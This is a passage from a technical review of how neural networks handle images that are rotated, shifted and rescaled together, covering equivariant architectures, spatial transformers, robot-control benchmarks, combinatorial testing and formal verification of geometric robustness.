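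This is encouraging for combined transformations, because combining groups multiplies their sizes but only adds their logarithms. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 shifts with wrap-around at the edges. Adding quarter turns gives 4,096 combined transformations, so exact averaging needs four times as many copies. For ε = 0.1, and with the largest constant that Tahmasebi and Weber give for the average over transformations, approximate averaging needs about 222 copies, up from about 185.

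However, ε limits only an average over inputs, so a model can still fail badly on individual images. The proof covers only finite groups, and scalings do not form one, since repeated doubling never returns an image to its original size. The proof also concerns averaging a finished model's outputs. Tahmasebi and Weber leave data augmentation to future work, so the theorem does not give the number of augmented copies a network needs in training.

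### How a group convolution shares weights

For an image f and a small filter ψ, an ordinary convolution computes:

h(x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − x)

The sum runs over pixels y, and the weights in ψ are the same at every position x. A group convolution extends this sharing to rotation by also applying turned copies of the filter:

h(x, θ) = Σ f(y) ψ(R(−θ)(y − x))

Here R(−θ) is the rotation by −θ. The result has one map for every angle θ, but all the maps use the same weights.

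Now rotate the image by α and shift it by t, so that the new image is f′(y) = f(R(−α)(y − t)). Writing z for R(−α)(y − t), the filter's argument becomes

R(−θ)(R(α)z + t − x) = R(α − θ)(z − R(−α)(x − t))

and therefore

h′(x, θ) = h(R(−α)(x − t), θ − α)

When an image is rotated by an angle α and shifted, the network's response maps h rotate and shift in the same way, and the responses for each angle move to the map for the angle α further on. If the network sums h over all positions and angles, the total stays the same. Because the derivation covers rotation and shift together, the network needs no separate training on, for example, a tilted bus near the edge of the image.

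Each later layer takes a stack of maps, one for each angle φ, and produces another stack, one for each angle θ. Its weights may depend on these angles only through the difference φ − θ, so with four quarter turns there are 16 pairs of input and output angles but only four sets of weights. Karella and colleagues note that a network is equivariant if each of its layers is.

A network that applies each filter at 8 angles and 4 scales produces 32 maps per filter, so a layer with 64 filters produces 2,048 maps instead of 64. The first layer has no more weights than an ordinary one, but it needs 32 times the memory and arithmetic. A later layer has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of maps for each pair of filters. Sharing reduces these to 56 sets of weights, one for each combination of 8 angle differences and 7 size ratios, but the network still has to compute all 1,024 convolutions. If the designer instead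 keeps the total at 64 maps, the layer has room for only two independent filters. Translation adds no maps, because each map already covers every position.

The guarantee is also limited to the angles in the stack. A network built for quarter turns has no guarantee at 25 degrees, and zero is its only angle within the range Engstrom and colleagues tested, 30 degrees either way. With eight angles, a bus can still be up to 22.5 degrees from the nearest one. Using eight angles also requires interpolation, because a 45-degree turn does not map a square pixel grid onto itself.

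Harmformer, a transformer for continuous rotation by Karella and colleagues, avoids keeping a separate map for each angle. Its filters have complex values whose phase advances by m cycles around the filter's centre. Rotating the image by α rotates the response map and adds mα to every phase but leaves the magnitudes unchanged. Three streams, with m equal to −1, 0 and 1, are enough to handle any angle. Finally, the network discards the phases and averages over positions, which makes its output invariant to combined rotation and translation, apart from errors caused by the pixel grid. In their tests, it stayed stable under any rotation, even when trained only on upright images.

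Splitting an image into patches also breaks a transformer's rotational symmetry, because each 16 by 16 patch receives a different set of pixels when the image turns. Patches of one pixel would restore the symmetry, but there would be 256 times as many, and because attention compares every pair, it would compute 65,536 times as many scores. Harmformer first shrinks the image with equivariant convolutions and then treats each remaining position as a patch.

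### Why scaling is harder to build in

If a network has eight copies of a filter, rotated in 45-degree steps, turning the image by 45 degrees moves each copy's responses to the next copy, and the last copy's responses move to the first. Sizes don't wrap around in this way. If the copies are instead 5, 10, 20 and 40 pixels wide and an object doubles in size, the responses of the three smaller copies move to the next size up, but those of the 40-pixel copy are lost because there is no 80-pixel copy. The 5-pixel copy also responds to details that were previously too small for any of the filters. The total over the four response maps can therefore change.

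Images also have limited size and resolution. An object 150 pixels wide no longer fits in a 224-pixel frame when it doubles in size. When it shrinks to 15 pixels, weight sharing cannot recover the lost detail. Rotation and translation lose much less information as long as the object stays in the frame.

Finer steps between sizes reduce the mismatch but require more maps. They seem worthwhile, since *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) found in experiments on small pictures of emoji that networks with smaller errors in scale equivariance were generally more accurate. But this is a correlation between models, and some other feature of the better designs could explain it.

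Aliasing makes every kind of built-in symmetry less exact. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* identifies it as the main way networks lose equivariance to continuous transformations. Even in networks designed for equivariance, the nonlinear functions applied to each activation contribute substantially to this loss, because they create fine detail that the grid cannot represent.

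### Equivariant transformers and larger scale

*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds every component of a standard vision transformer to be equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs for versions with a single symmetry built in. Swin-T is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

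| Model | Built-in symmetry | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | None | 6 | 74.28 |
| ViT-T | Quarter turns | 8 | 74.41 |
| ViT-T | Mirror reflection | 7 | 74.57 |
| ViT-B | None | 87 | 77.18 |
| ViT-B | Mirror reflection | 38 | 80.28 |
| Swin-T | None | 28 | 80.99 |
| Swin-T | Quarter turns | 28 | 82.07 |
| Swin-T | Mirror reflection | 31 | 81.10 |

The largest gain, 3.1 points with fewer than half the parameters, comes from mirror symmetry, so it is not evidence about rotation. The smaller size may also explain part of the gain. The ordinary ViT-B was probably overfitting, since it did worse than the ordinary ViT-S, which has 22 million parameters and scored 78.23 per cent. The gains for rotation are 0.1 and 1.1 points.

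All of these photographs are in their usual orientation, so the scores show that built-in symmetry can help ordinary recognition but don't test whether it protects against combined transformations. Fu and colleagues prove exact equivariance only for quarter turns and reflections, so the network may still be as sensitive to small shifts as ordinary transformers.

Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, tested when built-in symmetry helps. They trained very small transformers, with at most half a million parameters, on aerial photographs in 38 classes. Some used hexagonal patches, which allow equivariance to 60-degree rotations. With a tenth of the training data, about 64 images per class, the ordinary transformer was clearly worse than the equivariant ones, but with all the data there was practically no difference.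 More symmetry was not always better. With a tenth of the data, a network with three-fold rotation and reflection did slightly better than one with six-fold.

These results fit the common view that large datasets make built-in symmetry unnecessary. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested that view on a physics problem where rotations and translations occur together. In each scene, three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and the network must use two moments to predict where every corner of the objects' surfaces will be at the next. The paper compares an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections in three dimensions.

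With a fixed amount of computation, the equivariant network needed less data than the ordinary one. Training the ordinary network on randomly transformed scenes closed the gap if it went through the data thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network still had about half the error of the ordinary one at every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. In the curves that Brehmer and colleagues fitted to the results, the ordinary network's error was about 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the uncertainty is too great to tell whether the advantage is shrinking.

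Their experiment is the best evidence here that built-in symmetry for a combination of transformations remains useful as training grows. However, the networks received coordinates, so the experiment did not involve cropping or blur, and scaling was not among the symmetries. Training used far fewer operations than the roughly 10^25 that the paper gives for the largest language models of the time. Brehmer and colleagues also counted theoretical operations, but training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten, and the equivariant network used its hardware less efficiently. For image networks, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe could affect learned equivariance more than the architecture did.

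### Undoing the transformation first

Canonicalisation puts every input in a standard pose before recognition. For a dark shape on a white background, a program could move the shape's centre of mass to the middle, rescale the shape to a standard size and turn it until its long axis is horizontal. Any rotated, shifted and rescaled copies would then look the same, except that some could be turned 180 degrees from the others.

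The general argument is short. Let p(x) be the pose that the program estimates for image x, and suppose that transforming the image by T always changes the estimate to match, so that p(Tx) = T p(x). The standardised image is then

p(Tx)⁻¹ T x = p(x)⁻¹ T⁻¹ T x = p(x)⁻¹ x

which is the same as without T. Since T can be any similarity transformation, a combination is no harder than a single change. This requires an estimator that responds correctly to all combinations, so the original problem returns in the estimator. Pixels lost to cropping or shrinking also stay lost.

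A spatial transformer learns to estimate an object's pose from the classification error alone. In the 2015 tests in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, a convolutional network misclassified 0.8 per cent of digits that had been rotated, shifted and rescaled together. Adding the module reduced this to between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. It also reduced the error of a simpler network without convolutions from 5.2 per cent to between 0.8 and 0.9 per cent. Few tests of remedies combine all three changes as these did, but the networks were trained on the same distortions. In the later experiment by Chang and colleagues, a spatial transformer did poorly on unseen combinations of three changes, which suggests that the module does not reliably extend to combinations missing from training. The module adds little running time. A version with four modules for reading house numbers ran only 6 per cent slower than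 the plain network.

The original paper also placed spatial transformers deeper in the network, where they transform the feature maps instead of the image. Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance*, proved that transforming feature maps cannot in general give invariance to anything but shifts. Suppose one filter detects the letter W and another the letter M. Turning a picture of a W upside down makes the M filter respond. Turning the feature map back puts that response in the right place, but leaves it in the M map. A group convolution avoids this because it also moves responses between maps. Scaling adds another problem. A filter of fixed size covers the whole of a small object but only part of a large one, so resizing the map cannot recover the original responses.

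Finnveden and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with separate datasets for rotations of up to 90 degrees, shifts, and scaling by factors of 0.5 to 4. The last two rows of the table give the standard deviation of the digits' poses after the module had processed them, with scaling measured as the base-2 logarithm of the change in area.

| | Rotated digits | Shifted digits | Rescaled digits |
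|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no module | 1.71% | 1.61% | 1.38% |
| Error, module transforms the image | 1.08% | 1.10% | 0.85% |
| Error, module transforms feature maps | 1.32% | 1.16% | 0.96% |
| Remaining variation, image | 23.2° | 1.16 pixels | 0.319 |
| Remaining variation, feature maps | 47.2° | 1.15 pixels | 0.508 |

The module aligned shifted images equally well whether it transformed the image or the feature maps. For rotated images, the module on the feature maps barely reduced the spread of angles, which had a standard deviation of about 52 degrees at the start because the angles were distributed evenly between −90 and 90 degrees. The module that transformed the image still left a spread of 23 degrees, so the classifier after it needed some tolerance to rotation.

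The best design let the pose estimator reuse the classifier's deeper layers while still transforming the original image. On photographs of house numbers, it lowered the error from 3.88 to 3.26 per cent. Transforming the feature maps after the eighth layer raised the error to 4.00 per cent. The best design took 1.6 times as long to train as one with small modules on feature maps.

### A fix for shifts that did not help with rotation or scaling

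Aligning feature maps works for shifts but fails for rotation and scaling, and the same can be true of a much simpler change. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, modified VGG-16, an older convolutional network whose last layers treat each position separately. They inserted global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions, and then trained the final layers on 60,000 photographs from 160 ImageNet classes.

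To shift photographs without creating black borders, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tiled copies of each one into a mosaic, shifted the mosaic and cut out the centre. The original network had an average accuracy of 64 per cent. Averaged over shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction, it lost 0.09 in accuracy compared with centred images. A version with pooling at several depths lost 0.05 and had an average accuracy of 63.6 per cent. A version with pooling only at the end lost 0.06 and had an average accuracy of 66.4 per cent.

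They then tested rotations of up to 20 degrees and scale factors from 0.1 to 2.0. The pooled networks did no better than the original. The version with pooling at several depths was the most stable under shifts but did worst on rotation. Averaging over positions does not help when tilting an object makes different filters respond. Discarding the layout may even remove information that helps with tilted objects.

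Shifts were not fully solved either. In a small experiment with digits, accuracy fell as the image moved but recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's width. The cause is the aliasing that Azulay and Weiss described.

All these tests applied one transformation at a time, so they do not show how either network handles a tilted bus near the edge of the image. If the new network is less accurate on tilted images but more stable under shifts, it could do better or worse than the old one on images that are both tilted and shifted. An engineer who measured only shifts would see a clear improvement and might miss the drop in accuracy on tilted images.

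### Objects that move separately

Built-in symmetry usually concerns the whole picture, so the guarantee does not apply when a bus turns and the car beside it does not.

Attention between patches can change when one object turns and the rest of the picture does not. In the design of Fu and colleagues, each patch has a set of values for every quarter turn. In a simplified case, a bus patch and a car patch both have the values (1, 0, 0, 0), so their dot product is 1. If the whole picture turns, both become (0, 1, 0, 0) and the dot product is still 1. If only the bus turns, the dot product is 0. The network then mixes information between the patches differently, which can change its internal code for the car even though the car has not moved.

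When a bus in an image rotates and a car does not, the early layers of a group convolution can handle the two separately because their small filters cover only one object at a time. The responses to the bus rotate with it, while the responses to the car stay the same. The network can then keep the strongest response over all angles at each position, which removes each object's own rotation. But this also discards the angles between parts of the same object, so the network may no longer distinguish a face from one with its mouth upside down. In deeper layers, where filters cover both objects, the responses are no longer guaranteed to rotate with each object separately.

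A network can transform objects separately if it has one spatial transformer module for each. In another experiment in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, networks had to add two digits, each with its own random rotation, shift and size. A convolutional network was wrong on 14.7 per cent of the pairs. A network without convolutions was wrong on 18.5 per cent with one module and 5.8 per cent with two. Each digit was in its own input channel, so the network never had to separate overlapping objects. The number of modules also limits the number of objects the network can handle.

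### When orientation or size decides the answer

When a label depends on orientation, as with 6 and 9, or on size, training cannot fix a network whose architecture discards that information.

An equivariant network avoids this defect because it carries the angle through its layers, and only the final step, such as a sum over all angles, removes it. Karella and colleagues point out that Harmformer's phases retain the orientation, which makes it available for tasks that need it. In a network that reads digits, the designer can leave out the final step and let the last layer learn which angles matter. With augmentation, the designer can similarly choose the range of angles.

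Many symmetries hold only approximately. Tahmasebi and Weber give the example of medical images, where the left and right sides of the body roughly mirror each other. Softer constraints suit such data better, but a network that is only approximately symmetrical can still fail on some combinations of transformations.

Designers can also impose the symmetry in only some layers. Ông and Bökman proved that a transformer with fewer built-in symmetries can compute everything that a matching one with more symmetries can. They suggest using a large symmetry group in early layers and a smaller one in later layers, or starting training with the large group and gradually relaxing the constraint. They have not tested either idea.

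## Rare inputs, testing and verification

None of the remedies removes every error. A network that handles most combined transformations can still fail on one that is missing from both its training data and its test set. A camera on a delivery van records tilted buses, distant buses and buses at the edge of the frame every day, but it may go months without recording one that is all three.

### Rare combinations of common values

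Suppose a bus's angle, size and position vary independently, and call a value extreme if it is in the rarest 1 per cent for its factor. A million frames then contain about 10,000 with an extreme angle, 100 with an extreme angle and size, and one with all three extreme (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A network can therefore train on thousands of examples of each extreme value and almost none of the combination.

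A combination of rotation, translation and scaling that occurs in one frame in a million appears on average about once every nine hours on a camera recording 30 frames a second. Across a thousand such cameras, it appears about every 33 seconds.

Adding factors makes a frame more likely to contain some rare combination, although each particular combination stays rare. With ten independent factors, there are 120 ways to choose three, and about one frame in 8,800 has at least three extreme values. The camera records such a frame about every five minutes.

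Consecutive video frames are correlated, however. A bus that is tilted, distant and near the edge in one frame will still be so in the next. If each such episode lasts ten seconds, or 300 frames, and the combination still appears in one frame in a million, the episodes are about 116 days of recording apart. A nine-hour recording then has only about a 1 in 300 chance of containing one. A large video dataset can therefore hold far fewer different combinations than one would expect from its number of frames.

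The factors are not independent either. A knock to the camera tilts and displaces every object in view at once, and an overturned lorry is at an odd angle, in an odd place and perhaps unusually close. Suppose each factor has an extreme value in about 1 per cent of frames, and one frame in 10,000 has a cause of this kind that makes all three extreme. The combination is then about a hundred times as common as the product of their separate rates suggests. Counting angles, sizes and positions separately would not reveal the difference. Dependence can also make a combination rarer. For example, a distant vehicle is usually near the horizon and seldom at the bottom of the picture.

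### Objects in unusual poses

Computer graphics can show objects in poses that are rare in photographs. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) placed 17 three-dimensional models, including a tank, a forklift and a rocking chair, on three backgrounds each. They turned each object in steps of two degrees about one axis at a time, which gave 27,540 images. They chose objects that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90 per cent of the time within 10 degrees of upright, so a failure at other angles was unlikely to come from poor rendering.

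In a test of 38 networks, all now several years old, accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower for objects in unusual poses than for nearly upright ones. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points. The choice between convolutional networks and transformers made little difference, but the size of the training set mattered. The best network, a Noisy Student version of EfficientNet, had trained on 300 million images with rotation and shear among its augmentations. A model trained on 3.6 billion images without those augmentations did not beat it.

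When an object rotated in the image plane, weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright, but the best networks did better if it rotated with the object. The weaker networks apparently benefited from familiar scenery, while the mismatch between an upright road and a tilted vehicle hurt the stronger ones' performance.

Abbas and Deny then combined rotation about all three axes with shrinking, on a plain grey background. Accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points lower than on upright objects, and the best network still got 75 per cent right. For most networks, the joint accuracy was close to the accuracy under rotation multiplied by the accuracy under shrinking, so there was little sign that one change makes the other more damaging. This formula predicts slightly lower accuracy than the one used earlier for Engstrom and colleagues' results, because it does not divide by accuracy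 on unchanged images and so counts the errors on those twice. For a network with 95 per cent accuracy on upright objects, 80 per cent under rotation and 70 per cent under shrinking, it predicts 56 per cent instead of 59.

Models lost less accuracy on real images. On about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects, accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. The loss may be smaller because someone who walks around a chair films it from all sides but never upside down.

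The comparison with people in that study is informal. Abbas and Deny reviewed the best network's errors and judged that a person would have avoided some of them, such as labeling a cannon rotated 90 degrees as a harp. They excused errors on harder images, such as a hammerhead shark with its head hidden. They also cite experiments from 1985 in which people took longer to name an object the further it was rotated from upright, whereas a classifier takes the same time on every image.

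Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. GPT-5.2 matches rotated photographs almost perfectly, so the 2022 figures are a poor guide to how well current models recognise a familiar object at an odd angle. Wang and colleagues found that models are still much worse than people at judging how far the object has turned.

### Robots and moving cameras

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. An error in one frame changes the next movement and therefore the next image, so small errors can accumulate. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests three such models with shifted or rotated camera images in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives success rates before any extra training. The last row is a prediction for both changes together, calculated from the other rows by assuming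 the failures are independent.

| Tasks completed (%) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 70.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |
| Shifted images | 25.3 | 86.5 | 52.5 |
| Rotated images | 43.5 | 95.3 | 82.3 |
| *Predicted for shift and rotation together* | 15.6 | 85.4 | 48.1 |

Xie and colleagues did not apply shifts and rotations together. The combinations they tested paired a damaged instruction with a change in colour or a hidden part of the image. Which of the two, shift or rotation, does more harm also depends on their strength. In a second comparison in the same paper, with different settings, OpenVLA completed 42.9 per cent of tasks under shifts and 22.3 per cent under rotations, the reverse of the order in the table. After training first on altered inputs and then on clean ones, π0 reached 88.8 per cent under shifts and 91.5 per cent under rotations. On a real robot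 arm, rotating the image cut OpenVLA-OFT's successes at placing a cube on a plate from 8 in 10 to 3 in 10, though ten trials are too few for a precise estimate.

Moving the camera naturally combines rotation, translation and scaling, because every object in the image turns, shifts and changes size at once. It also brings new sides into view. On *LIBERO-Plus*, a robot benchmark that varies the camera among other things, success fell from over 90 per cent to below 30 per cent, according to *AnyCamVLA* (2026). In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), a simulated camera circled the robot by up to 90 degrees either way. From viewpoints absent from training, the robot-control model π0 completed 33.2 per cent of tasks, and 51.4 per cent with the paper's proposed method.

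The drop in performance varies with the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports real-robot trials with a camera position held out of training. A model trained on several views put headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts, and one also trained to act consistently across views did so in 14 of 30. The second model succeeded in all 30 attempts with a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less precise alignment.

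*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the one study that applies many changes at once, tested 12 models and scored each by the share of its normal success that it kept. The average was 16.5 per cent when the robot arm started in an unusual position and its movements were noisy. It fell to 8.5 per cent when changes in object size, image shift and camera height were combined with noisy movements, and to 2.9 per cent when eight changes were combined.

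These figures do not show that the changes make each other worse. Xiao and colleagues describe the series as going from one category of change to three, but the number of changes also rose, from two to four to eight. They also chose the combinations because these badly degraded two reference models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA.

The paper also reports that, at the most damaging setting of each single change, those two models kept on average 64.2 per cent of their success under image shift, 68.1 per cent with an enlarged object and 30.4 per cent with noisy movements. Multiplying these gives 13.3 per cent. When all three were combined with the change in camera height, π0.5 kept 17.7 per cent and DeepThinkVLA 13.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because the single tests used 18 scenarios and the joint test 270, and the settings may differ. Even so, separate losses of this size are enough to produce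 the low joint scores.

Training on combinations helped more than training on single changes. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations recorded under the four-change combination and close variants of it. On scenarios held out of training, its score under the same combination rose by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning on a larger set of demonstrations from *LIBERO-Plus*, which changes one factor at a time, raised the score by 10.9 points. Part of the difference comes from testing both models on the combination that the first had trained on.

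### Locating an aircraft from its camera

Unlike a classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong, a system that estimates a position can be wrong by any distance. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, studied a system for landing aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. They counted an estimate as a failure if it was more than 1,000 metres off, a generous limit given that the median error on unaltered images was about 200 metres.

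They rotated the images, as happens when an aircraft banks, and changed the contrast, as clouds or glare might. For each of 100 images, they searched for the most damaging setting in three ways. They followed the gradient of the error, as Engstrom and colleagues had done with classifiers, and they drew settings at random. They also used GeoRobust, which divides the range of settings into boxes, tests a point in each and subdivides the boxes most likely to contain the worst case.

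The gradient method did no better than random draws with rotation alone and clearly worse with rotation and contrast together, because it again got stuck at settings that were worse than nearby ones but not the worst overall. GeoRobust caused the largest errors throughout. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, it pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within two seconds of search per image, while the gradient method stalled at about 500 metres. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and strong contrast changes, the model could be made to fail on almost every image.

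This joint worst-case search shows that the system's tolerance to rotation depends on its distance from the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, rotations of around 15 degrees were enough to make it fail on 90 per cent of images, while further away it took about 30 degrees. Like any search of this kind, it cannot show whether rotation and contrast interact.

After ten steps, the boxes that GeoRobust was still subdividing covered less than a fifth of the range. Theau and Ducoffe treat the rest of the range as safe, but that conclusion is too strong. GeoRobust sets boxes aside because others look more promising, and it is certain to find the worst case only if the search runs forever.

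### Random sampling

If 1 per cent of combinations cause an error, 299 independent random draws have just over a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 300 such draws produce no failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

The method requires no knowledge of the network and works equally well for two factors or twenty, because only the share of failing combinations matters. For the same reason, it is slow to find rare failures. Finding one that affects one combination in a million takes about three million draws. That is 28 hours of recording if each video frame is an independent draw, but almost a year if each draw is one of the ten-second episodes described earlier.

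A tester who generates images can encounter rare combinations sooner by sampling extreme angles and sizes more often than they occur on the road. The measured failure rate then applies only to that set of generated images. Converting it into a rate for real use requires knowing how often each combination occurs on the road, which cannot be determined from separate counts of each factor.

### Covering every pair of values

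Combinatorial testing chooses tests so that every pair, or every triple, of values from different factors occurs at least once. If each of the four parameters of a similarity transformation takes three values, testing every combination requires 81 tests, but nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

| Test | Angle | Size | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | Full | Left | Top |
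| 2 | 0° | Half | Centre | Middle |
| 3 | 0° | Quarter | Right | Bottom |
| 4 | 15° | Full | Centre | Bottom |
| 5 | 15° | Half | Right | Top |
| 6 | 15° | Quarter | Left | Middle |
| 7 | 30° | Full | Right | Middle |
| 8 | 30° | Half | Left | Bottom |
| 9 | 30° | Quarter | Centre | Top |

There are 54 pairs of values and each test contains six, so covering every pair takes at least nine tests. Covering every triple takes 27. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. With 13 factors of three values each, 15 of the roughly 1.6 million combinations cover every pair.

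The guarantee covers only pairs of the values tested. If a network always fails on quarter-size objects at 30 degrees, wherever they are, test 9 will reveal it. If it fails only when such an object is also on the left, the nine tests will miss it, because they contain just 36 of the 108 triples. They also don't test 22 degrees, and networks can fail at one angle while succeeding on either side of it. A tester therefore has to repeat the set on many images and with different values.

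*DeepTest*, a 2018 tool for testing networks that steer cars, was an early attempt to search combinations of image changes without trying them all. It applied changes such as rotation, shifting, blur and rain to road images, and favoured combinations that activated neurons that earlier tests had not. A test can activate a new neuron without using a new combination of angle and size, so activating many neurons does not show that every pair of values has been tested.

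Xiao and colleagues used a greedy shortcut. They first tested 268 settings one at a time on the two reference models and ranked the factors by the damage they did. They then tried only 22 combinations built from that ranking and kept three. This procedure can miss a harmful pair if each member looks harmless alone.

### Predicting a combination from its parts

Bounja and Sakat (2026) proved in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* that adding a network's reactions to a small rotation and to a small shift can wrongly predict its reaction to both together, however small the changes are. This happens because of the way software blends neighbouring pixels. Testers therefore can't rely on the sum to save even more tests.

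A row of three pixels with the values 0, 1, 0 illustrates the problem. Suppose a slight rotation moves the picture at this spot 0.3 pixels to the right, and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels to the left. Either change alone lowers the middle pixel from 1 to 0.7, because blending lowers a bright peak whichever way it moves. Together the movements cancel and the pixel keeps its value of 1, but adding the two losses gives a predicted value of 0.4. With movements of 0.03 pixels, the losses add up to 0.06 but the true loss is still zero, so the error shrinks only in proportion to the movement.

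Such errors can cancel out across an image. Bounja and Sakat weight each pixel by how much it affects the top class's lead over a rival, to see how much of the effect reaches the network's decision. They derive a formula for the joint change that accounts for the combined movement at every pixel. In a search on CIFAR-10, rotations and shifts chosen with this formula changed the network's answer 51 times, compared with 41 for those chosen by adding the network's separate reactions to each.

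On 256 photographs, each transformed 64 times, adding the network's separate reactions to the transformations wrongly predicted whether its answer would change in 11.97 per cent of cases. The joint formula was wrong in 10.23 per cent. Taking a small step in the combined direction and measuring the result reduced the error to 10.00 per cent, but took more computation. The gain is modest, though it is direct evidence that resampling alone can make rotation and translation interact, whatever the network has learned.

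### Certifying a whole range

Testing can find failures, but it cannot rule them out between the tested settings. Formal verification aims to prove that a network's answer for a given image stays the same for every setting in a range. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which speeds up an earlier method, DeepG.

As an image rotates, each pixel's value follows a curved, irregular path. Super-DeepG encloses that path between two straight lines, one always below it and one always above. For the lower line, the method proceeds as follows:

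1. It calculates the pixel's value at a few sample angles and finds the line Aθ + B that lies below all the samples and as close to them as possible.
2. It calculates a limit L on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range into short intervals of width w. Within an interval, the gap can be no smaller than its value at the midpoint minus L × w/2. If the smallest possible gap is negative, the method lowers the line by that amount.

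Suppose the gap at a midpoint is 0.01, the interval is 0.1 degrees wide and L is 0.4 per degree. The gap could be as small as 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.01 elsewhere in the interval, so the line has to drop by 0.01 to stay at or below the true value at every angle, including unsampled ones.

A separate program, the verifier, carries the lines for all the pixels through the network layer by layer to compute a lower and an upper bound on each class's score. If the lower bound for "school bus" is above the upper bound for every other class, the verifier certifies that answer for the whole range. Otherwise, the network may fail somewhere in the range, or the bounds may be too loose to decide.

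The table gives results for small networks, each tested on 100 images. Each row may use a different network, so accuracy on unchanged images also varies. The scaling and shear ranges appear to be percentages.

| One transformation at a time | Range | Correct when unchanged (%) | Certified (%) | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, MNIST | ±30° | 98 | 98 | 210.7 | 0.40 |
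| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74 | 65 | 2,389.7 | 7.58 |
| Scaling, CIFAR-10 | ±1 | 79 | 75 | 248.1 | 0.83 |
| Shear, CIFAR-10 | ±2 | 72 | 69 | 278.3 | 0.71 |
| Translation, MNIST | ±1 pixel each way | 99 | 98 | 460.9 | 1.34 |

Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG in every case. It was faster partly because it ran on a graphics card, while DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18 per cent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.73 seconds per image.

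Cohen and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to compositions, but the results in the table cover only single transformations, and certifying each one does not certify the mixture. In their experiments, they split the CIFAR-10 rotation range into 20 intervals, the scaling range into 2 and the MNIST translation range into 100 small squares, 122 pieces in all. Covering every mixture would take 20 × 2 × 100 = 4,000 pieces. At the 0.38 seconds that one rotation interval took, this would come to about 25 minutes per image instead of a few seconds. The true time would probably be longer, since a piece that spans four parameters needs more samples for equally tight bounds.

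Describing the camera's motion can avoid some of this growth. When a camera turns to the side, a flat traffic sign shifts, changes size and becomes distorted in the image, but one number, the angle, determines all three changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) certifies networks against such motions. A homography is the rule that links two views of the same flat surface. Unlike an affine transformation, it divides by depth, so parallel lines can converge.

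Their method also samples each pixel's value, fits lines and shifts them by a margin based on how fast the value can change. It uses two joined line segments instead of one, so it follows a curved path more closely. Their verifier can in principle settle every case, given enough time. The table shows the share of 100 images per dataset that they certified for each motion alone.

| Certified (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
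|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Movement along x, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Movement along y, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Movement along z, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks best tolerated roll, a turn about the line of sight that only rotates the picture, and movement along y, which shears it. The other motions add perspective distortion. For the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 attempts timed out, so those cases are undecided rather than proven failures.

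Computing the bounds took an average of 42 seconds for MNIST and about 31 minutes for CIFAR-10. Verifying the network was quicker for those two datasets, but took almost an hour and a half for the traffic signs. The range that can be certified is also small. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76 per cent for a yaw of up to 1 degree to 25 per cent at 5 degrees and zero at 10. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16 per cent of images against camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent against rotations of 1 degree. These benchmarks test each motion separately, so they do not cover a camera that both turns and moves.

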